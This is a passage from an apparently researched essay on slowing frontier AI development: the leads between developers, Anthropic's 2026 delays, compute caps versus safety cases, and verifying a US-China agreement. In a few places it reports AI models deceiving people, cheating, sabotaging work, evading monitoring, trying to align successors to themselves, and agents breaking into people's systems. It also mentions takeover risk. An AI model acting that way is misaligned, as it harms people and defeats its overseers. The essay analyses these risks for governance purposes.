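If the follower doesn't change its pace, a delay of d by a leader with a lead of L postpones the date when anyone first reaches the dangerous level by d or L, whichever is smaller. Suppose a developer three months ahead of its rivals slows down by a year. A rival now gets there first, three months later than the leader would have, and the leader's other nine months of delay add nothing. Researchers who need a year get only three months. A developer that isn't in front gains no time this way, however long it waits.

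Acting at a higher level helps mainly by increasing L, because the developers most likely to overtake have to slow down too.

### How long the leads are

Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

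AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave them with less to copy.

| Who slows down | Who could overtake them | Time before that happens |
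|---|---|---|
| One American developer | other American developers | rarely more than a few months |
| All American developers | Chinese developers | about 4 to 12 months |
| American and Chinese developers | developers elsewhere, or secret projects | years, perhaps decades |

The last row assumes that both states keep their agreement and deal with anyone outside it.

Theft could wipe out any of these leads. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after an American company built it. Slowing research while rushing to improve security could therefore lengthen the American lead when it matters most. This is a good argument for Anthropic's six-week delay, since one of its main purposes was to protect the model's weights. If the delay prevents a theft, it could preserve much more than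 six weeks of the lead.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Amodei's November essay describes three measures that affect when Anthropic trains, uses or sells its models:

- *Training.* Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and safety work has not progressed enough by then.
- *Use in research.* The 14-day wait before a new model works on its successors applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as an experiment.
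- *Release.* Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The pause in releases protects the public from misuse and reduces Anthropic's sales, but does little to slow research. The limit on employees' use may slow research somewhat, although it applied to only one model.

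Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had already moved dozens in recent months. These transfers could slow capabilities work a little, and they also give Anthropic a better chance of using the extra time well.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the six weeks is a real delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that someone would probably expose it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to compare the delay with the company's earlier plans.

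### What the delays add up to

Lifland estimated the effects of these measures with the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI does a growing share of AI research, which speeds up further AI progress. He gives results for two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate nearly all white-collar work.

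| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's researchers keep working. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned since November, so the model should be better than the one they would have trained in November.

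Amodei says smaller-scale research will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay, while Lifland's figure implies that developers recover more than 90% of it. They may be referring to different delays, because the next model could arrive weeks late even if a more dangerous one several generations later is hardly delayed. Lifland also thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

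A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because the wait repeats with every new model. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build the next. If all research stopped during each wait, four generations would lose eight weeks. In practice, people and older models continue the research, so the loss is smaller, but it still adds up. This probably explains why the second milestone moves further than the first.

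These figures are very uncertain. They are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and the simulation can't yet be checked against reality because no one has observed fully automated AI research. The estimate for a 60 to 90 day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the developer keeps waiting throughout rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

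A 14-day wait might delay a company by four weeks, and a company with a lead of a few months could still stay in front. A 90-day wait might delay it by five months, in which case an American rival would probably overtake it, though the United States as a whole might stay ahead of China. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

### How much time safety work needs

Amodei thinks that a year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. Current models can act coherently in the world and deceive people in significant ways, so researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could do neither. He compared studying them to learn how to align later systems with studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

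The AI Futures Project also thinks a year would help, although Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The project's August essay gives an example in which AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation by the United States alone lowers that to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. This is arguably a large reduction, but 40% is still far from very small. The two sides disagree more about how much danger would remain after a year than about whether the year is worth having.

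The time that safety work needs also depends on how much AI speeds it up. According to ABC News, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with much help from AI, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If AI speeds up alignment research just as much, researchers can learn as much in six months as they used to in a year. But if it speeds up only capabilities research, they will have half as long as before to prepare for each new level of ability. Alignment may well be harder to speed up, because it's harder to tell whether a model is trustworthy than whether it has completed a well-specified task.

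Developers can also put more resources into safety without delaying capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk scenario. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

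The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is. If they are roughly right, one company could do a good deal alone, because it would lose sales but not its place at the front of research. The lost sales could still hurt it later by leaving it less money to buy chips.

### Caps on computing power or safety cases

A government could slow its AI developers by limiting the resources they put into research or by setting conditions on the models they produce. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to both but more enthusiastic about the second. He would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of approach *safety-case-based pacing*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

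The AI Futures Project currently prefers to cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this could work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the shares, and an independent auditor verifies them.
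4. It moves computing power from capability research to customers and safety until it is under the cap.

The company in Larsen and Dean's example spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as a deal with China.

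Some theoretical work suggests that limiting computing power would slow AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, task length does too, so a length that had doubled every four months would double every eight. But the model assumes that AI cannot set off an explosion of progress through better software alone, and preventing such an explosion is one of the main purposes of a slowdown.

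Amodei prefers conditions on models because they reward safety work. A company that finds a convincing way to align its next model can train it sooner, whereas under a cap it would have to go as slowly as a careless rival.

The AI Futures Project recognised this weakness in August. A fixed cap gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the risk is greater and AI can help more with alignment. A cap also doesn't require a company to withdraw a model it has caught trying to align its successor to itself. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that time is most valuable during certain critical periods. Since nobody knows exactly when these will come, it recommends controls that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

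In the same essay, the project described limits on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as its best guess at the ideal system. It now thinks they are wrong for now, mainly because they depend on judgements that nobody can yet make reliably. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure in each hour of flight. The AI assessors in the project's example would have to decide whether a company's risk of causing a takeover was above or below 1% a month. Companies would press them for lenient answers, and a government could use its discretion to punish a company it disliked. A cap would treat every company alike and make cheating easier to prove.

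Caps still require some difficult judgements. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't draw a sharp line between safety and capability research. They would count any work that benefits capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This would discourage cheating but also put some useful safety work under the cap.

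The two sides are closer on waiting periods. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a much longer version of Amodei's 60 to 90 days. A waiting period has the most effect if AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, and little otherwise, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to object.

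### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Anthropic could use its own delay to measure how much alignment improves with each extra month. Before January, it could record how often a current model cheats, sabotages its work or evades monitoring, then retrain the model with the new safety methods and test it again. The outside evaluators would need to keep some of the tests secret so that Anthropic could not train the model to pass them. Rapid improvement would support Amodei's view that a year or two is enough. Failures that persisted, or came back in more capable models, would strengthen the case for a much longer slowdown. Success with current models would still be limited evidence about superintelligence, which may fail in new ways.

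The other thing to measure is how competitors respond. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. If competitors followed, the pause could last much longer than the company's original lead. If they didn't, the company would lose a limited amount of time and everyone would have better evidence that a voluntary slowdown doesn't work.

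That evidence may be hard to interpret. A rival could postpone its next training run while releasing models it had already finished, or bring the run forward without telling anyone. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Audited records of computing power would help, and a company could begin publishing its own without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

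## Whether an agreement between rival states can be checked and enforced

A rival government has little reason to trust a company's published records, even audited ones, because it did not choose the auditor and can't see what the company left out. A treaty between rivals therefore needs verification, meaning checks that the other parties can trust.

Agreements that simply help countries coordinate hardly need checking or enforcement. A country that ignores a common format for reporting AI incidents, for example, mainly makes its own reports harder to read, and the others notice at once. Promises to hold back need more checking because a country can gain by breaking them in secret. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected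 in 1989.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is holding back. How confident it has to be depends on the penalty for cheating. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses P if the others catch it, which happens with probability q. It expects (1 − q)G − qP from cheating, so it does better to comply when

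q > G/(G + P).

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. Any chance of detection above 25% is then enough to deter it. If it would lose only 2, the chance has to exceed 83%. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for imperfect checks. But the other states also have to discover the cheating while they can still respond, and they may be unable to respond if the cheater has already built superintelligence.

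### Why computing power is the usual handle

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data or algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect the training. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can measure how much computing the chips do.

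Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore monitor nearly the whole supply.

### Chip production and sales

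Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already follow new AI chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss roughly a million.

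A method for locating chips remotely is close to ready. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could instead count the chips in each data centre and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this is possible immediately if governments let inspectors in.

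### Data centres

A large data centre needs so much cooling that analysts can recognise it in satellite images. Smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the chip speed that the draft treaty's limits assume:

| Size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
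|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | cooling equipment far too large for the building | 1 day | 16 weeks |
| 1,000 | the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels | 11 days | 3 years |
| 100 | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 16 weeks | 31 years |

The draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that computers in a hidden container could exceed in about four months. A limit of 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, would be much easier to check, because breaking it within a few months would require either a site that satellites can probably find or many small sites working together.

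In one test, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s use, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either, because a 100-chip site uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding a number near the upper end would be difficult. They add that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

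### Training runs

An observer cannot tell by looking at a data centre whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to Ansari, software can distinguish training from other work with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the work.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a more reliable method that would also protect secrets:

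1. Both sides inspect the data centre and install devices that record the traffic between its chips.
2. The devices turn the traffic into short codes. A code reveals nothing about the data, but the operator can't later substitute different data without the code failing to match.
3. The operator takes the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, test whether the work followed the rules and report only the result.

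Inspectors also have to add up the hours that the chips ran. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of those hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run.

Engineers are now building parts of this system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a recording device that both sides could trust. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot with recording devices on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the failures. This is a better test than a manufacturer's demonstration, although a rival state would have far more money and time than that team.

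None of these devices can reveal chips that a state never declared. A cheat could also split a training run into jobs small enough to need no approval under the draft treaty. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have been trained in 58 such jobs of 10²² operations each.

### Research inside companies

Much important research needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

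Researchers are easier to watch, because perhaps tens of thousands of people in the world can advance frontier AI and a secret project would have to recruit some of them. Scher lists 28 ways of checking on research, including interviews, AI review of companies' code and full-time inspectors like those at every American nuclear plant. He puts whistleblowers first among the ways of finding secret projects. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for a whistleblower's family to such rewards.

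Of the verification methods, whistleblowing and interviews need the least new technology, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). But a government can undermine both by choosing loyal staff and punishing those who talk. They may also become less useful as AI takes over research, because a secret project will need fewer people who might report it.

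### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | yes, on the same condition |
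| Pool resources for a common goal | yes | yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | no | maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | no | yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

A treaty on the pace of development depends on the fourth row. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites. But their "yes" also assumes that governments will pay for the work and install the equipment, and most of that work has not begun.

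Some equipment for checking an agreement could be ready much sooner than the rest. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices might take only several months of focused work, though they admit that nobody knows how hard large-scale installation would be. For new features inside the chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough data centres have the new chips. Each state would also struggle to confirm that the other hadn't hidden something in such a complex chip.

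Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who can walk through a data centre and read its code often don't need advanced technology to find out what it is doing. A treaty could therefore start soon with intrusive inspections and relax them as better equipment became available, but the first years would be the hardest for governments to accept.

### What is weakening the handle

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less computation. If the present trend continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a container of 100 chips could then train it in four months. New chip features would probably arrive too late to prevent this, since they would take at least five and a half years. The draft treaty's limits on research could slow the trend, but research is harder to check than data centres.

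Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on several continents linked by ordinary internet connections. One group's computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes, which makes the training harder to recognise. Nobody knows yet whether this method can produce frontier models.

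The third difficulty is that China is building its own chip industry. Tracking works best while all advanced chips pass through a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Ansari found sharp disagreement about how soon China could do without them. One assessment put this "years if not decades away", while another described Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs. A treaty could still allow verification by placing inspectors in Chinese factories, but the United States and its allies could no longer track those chips without China's consent.

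### Making a violation costly

The simplest penalty is *reciprocity*, in which each side stops complying if the other does. The United States did this in 2019, when it accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles and then left the treaty. Both countries were then free to build the missiles, so the penalty defeated the treaty's purpose. Reciprocity works better if each side makes many small concessions, because either side can then answer a small violation by withdrawing one of them.

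States can use sanctions to punish a country that breaks an agreement without restarting the AI race. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to sharply restrict trade with China to obtain a mutual slowdown. It also argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so threats will not make up for unequal terms. However, China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths. Rhodium Group, a research firm, interpreted a later American decision to loosen chip controls as partly an admission that such pressure from China works.

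Members could also make access to chips conditional on good behaviour, though threatening to withhold chips achieves little if the other government doesn't want its companies to depend on them. The United States has begun to try this outside any treaty. In January 2026 it lifted its ban on selling H200 chips to China, but buyers must show that they have adequate security and won't use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. By May, Nvidia had not completed any sales. The American commerce secretary blamed Chinese policy, according to The Washington Times. China's internet regulator had told companies the previous autumn not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

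Engineers have proposed chips that slow to 1% of their normal speed unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. This would make the threat of enforcement immediate, but few countries would accept chips that a foreign government could switch off. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disabled a chip might help, though Ansari found no detailed design for this.

### Export controls without an agreement

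Export controls don't need the rival's consent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts chipmaking equipment. Ansari quotes an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the best chips, despite some smuggling.

But the controls may also encourage China to become self-sufficient. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes a legitimate debate about whether the controls hold China back or help its chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers at home. A theoretical model that Ansari cites supports both sides. In the model, very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while weak ones are easy to evade.

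*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes limiting the total computing power that China can buy instead of keeping its chips a generation behind. The United States could also use this limit in negotiations, raising it step by step as China accepted inspections. But if controls drive China to make all its own chips, the United States will lose this bargaining tool and much of its ability to track the chips.

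### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a dangerous project would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run. If these failed, it could openly attack power stations or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat already exists, because no major power would quietly let a rival gain such an advantage. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

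This form of enforcement could work without a treaty, but it depends on detecting the project in time. Judging how close a rival is to superintelligence is much harder than recognising a nuclear launch, so a government might attack a harmless data centre or overlook a dangerous one. If AI were improving itself quickly, the government might have only weeks to decide. An attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and it might delay the rival's project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

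### Montreal, Kyoto and AI

Barrett's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto treaties suggests that an agreement lasts longer if the penalty for leaving takes effect immediately. Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-members worked this way. Each new member left non-members with fewer trading partners, so joining became more attractive as the treaty grew. The restrictions also gave companies little reason to move factories to non-member countries.

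Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period. It could avoid them by leaving or by bargaining for an easier target. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions for most countries, because they have to import their chips. It could also compensate them, as the protocol did for developing countries, perhaps by giving them access to computing power. The same approach would not work between the United States and China, because the United States controls much of the chip supply, China is building its own, and a treaty would fail if either stayed out. Cheap substitutes also helped the Montreal Protocol, but nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model.

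AI differs from both cases in how quickly a state could benefit from cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The treaty survived six years of undetected cheating because the damage accumulated slowly. Taking six years to detect cheating would be far too slow for an AI treaty if a secret project could give one state a decisive advantage.

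### Why the United States and China resist

Chatham House, a British policy institute, described a deadlock between the United States and China before the September 2026 summit. The United States hosts many of the leading companies, so it can regulate them at home and has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House concluded that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis.

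China's objection has become easier to meet, at least in theory. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights or data. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on possible methods for verifying an agreement without giving up secrets. They wrote that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Neither publication commits the Chinese government to anything.

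The American objection is harder to solve with technology because it concerns restraint itself. Washington has moved a little on dialogue. After the Beijing summit in May, China announced talks on AI while the United States issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In September, both governments confirmed the talks and the incident channel. But SCSP (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither agreed to slow down. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering".

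In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Harack and colleagues consider weapons the hardest area to verify, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether either country would accept inspectors in its data centres.

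The United States and China could test whether they can monitor each other's AI chips without first agreeing to slow down. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because Americans doubted that they could check Soviet compliance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped the two sides agree on how to verify the limit. The United States and China could run a similar experiment on a small group of chips that holds no secrets, where each side tries to fool the other's monitoring devices.

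## What it costs to choose the wrong level

The 1974 treaty on nuclear tests took sixteen years to come into force, and a treaty on AI could take as long. A government that waits for one may delay measures it could take alone. But if the danger crosses borders, a government acting alone may spend a lot and get little protection. Economists have compared these two mistakes in their work on dividing tasks between central and local government.

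### Oates's theorem

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates published the *decentralisation theorem*. It applies when what one region provides has no effect on people elsewhere, and when a central government could not provide it more cheaply. Letting each region choose for itself is then at least as good as giving all of them the same level of service. It is better if people in different regions want different levels, because any single level will be too high or too low for some of them.

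A central government could match this result by giving each region exactly what it wants. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, explains that it usually doesn't because central officials know too little about each place and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some areas more than others. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, adds that regions may misreport their wishes if an honest answer would leave them paying for others. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would have the same temptation, for example to exaggerate the burden inspections would place on them.

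When one region's choices affect another, separate decisions also do harm, because each region ignores the effects on its neighbours. The better level then depends on whether this does more harm than a single rule that fits no region exactly.

### Two countries and one rule

Suppose two countries each decide how much effort to put into testing AI systems. Country i chooses effort xᵢ at a cost of xᵢ²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. It gains aᵢ(xᵢ + s·xⱼ), where aᵢ is the value it puts on protection, xⱼ is the other country's effort, and s is the *spillover*, the share of that effort that also protects country i. The worried country has a = 1 + d and the relaxed one has a = 1 − d, so d measures how much they differ.

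If they act separately, each stops when another unit would cost more than it brings that country, which happens at xᵢ = aᵢ. Their combined welfare is then

1 + d² + 2s(1 − d²).

If both must make the same effort x, their combined welfare is 2(1 + s)x − x². This is largest at x = 1 + s, where it equals

(1 + s)².

The table below gives the results for d = 0.5. The last column is for an ideal agreement that sets a different effort for each country.

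| Spillover | Separate action | Best uniform rule | Ideal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 2.15 | 2.56 | 2.60 |

When the spillover is small, countries do better acting separately than under a uniform rule, and even an ideal agreement would add only 0.01, which would hardly cover the cost of negotiating it. The uniform rule and separate action do equally well at a spillover of about 0.31, and the uniform rule does much better when the spillover is large. If the countries valued protection equally, the uniform rule would never be worse than separate action.

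Koethenbuerger studied a similar model with different assumptions about what people want. In some versions, increasing the spillover at first favours separate action even more. But once the uniform rule becomes the better option, a larger spillover never makes separate action better again.

The uniform rule can raise total welfare while leaving one country worse off. With a spillover of 0.6, it raises the worried country's welfare from 1.58 to 2.56 but cuts the relaxed country's from 0.58 to zero. The relaxed country would refuse to sign unless the worried country compensated it. The worried country gains enough to do this, but without compensation, the relaxed country will push for a weaker rule.

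Suppose the less worried country gets the uniform rule it likes best, an effort of 0.8. If neither country may do more than this, their combined welfare is 1.92, which is worse than having no agreement. If 0.8 is only a minimum, the worried country will keep making its own effort of 1.5, and combined welfare will rise to about 2.38. A weak international rule can therefore be useful as a minimum, but it can do harm if it becomes a maximum. This could happen if the rule overrides stricter national laws, or if companies treat compliance as the end of their responsibilities.

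### The price of delay

The uniform rule gives no protection until governments agree on it. For the case with the large spillover, the next table shows average welfare over a fixed period, depending on how much of that period is spent on talks. Separate action for the whole period would give average welfare of 2.15.

| Share of the period spent on talks | Nobody acts meanwhile | Separate action continues |
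|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.52 |
| 16% | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 2.36 |

If nobody acts during the talks, the agreement does more harm than good once the talks take more than about 16% of the period, or about 19 months out of ten years. If separate action continues during the talks, a delay only makes the gain smaller. So a government that wants a treaty should normally go ahead with its own law while it negotiates, and a company should keep testing its models while it lobbies for regulation.

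Negotiating an international agreement can sometimes delay domestic action. A government may hold back its own restrictions as a bargaining chip, since a rival has less reason to make concessions for something it is already getting. Ministries also have few people who understand AI, and those who spend a year negotiating abroad can't write rules at home. If slowing down alone achieves little, a delay in reaching a joint slowdown does almost as much harm as it would if nobody had acted.

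*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason to start with domestic governance. It concedes that AI may one day be so powerful that the world needs ambitious joint control, but argues that there is no path to it at present. Brief chances for cooperation may come later, and the United States will be better placed to take them if its own system already works. Because this argument is about timing, both people who want a treaty and people who doubt there will be one could act on it.

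### When the level is too low

In the example with the large spillover, the relaxed country makes an effort of 0.5, but would make 1.4 under the ideal agreement. Its effort is low because it doesn't count the benefit of its testing to its neighbour, not because it is reckless. The people whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 were in the same position as that neighbour.

The example also assumes that one country's caution never makes the other more dangerous, but it can if the risky activity moves. Suppose a country hosts ten dangerous experiments a year, each with a 1% chance of an accident, and bans them. Eight move to a country where the chance is 3%. The expected number of accidents rises from 0.1 to 0.24 a year, and would have fallen only if three or fewer experiments had moved. Anthropic similarly argues against pausing alone because doing so could leave the frontier to developers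 with weaker protections. Whether it is right depends on how much of the work others would take over and how much less careful they would be.

Competition between governments doesn't always lead them to weaken their rules. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave the American states some responsibility for the environment, and the states could have attracted factories by relaxing their rules. According to Oates, a handful of studies looked for this race to the bottom, and none found that the states spent less on controlling pollution or that the environment got worse. There was some evidence of a race to the top. Oates concludes that governments should harmonise their rules where there is a specific problem to solve, instead of presuming that competition is destructive.

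The pollution studies offer only modest reassurance about AI. People who live near a factory breathe its smoke and can vote against the politicians who allowed it, whereas the victims of an AI accident may live in another country. Specialists are also more worried about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive pressure and failures of governance at 14 to 17% if current practice continues. These figures are opinions about an unprecedented situation, while Oates was describing what had happened.

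A measure at too low a level can also stop people from looking for a better one. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on the American approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. They might have checked more the first time if they had known how much of the work Boeing did itself. A government that accepts another country's audit of an AI model would need to know who did the tests.

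### When the level is too high

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) give the fullest comparison of central and scattered institutions for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. They studied the history of treaties on trade, the environment and other subjects and found good arguments on both sides, but that history shows how slow large negotiations can be.

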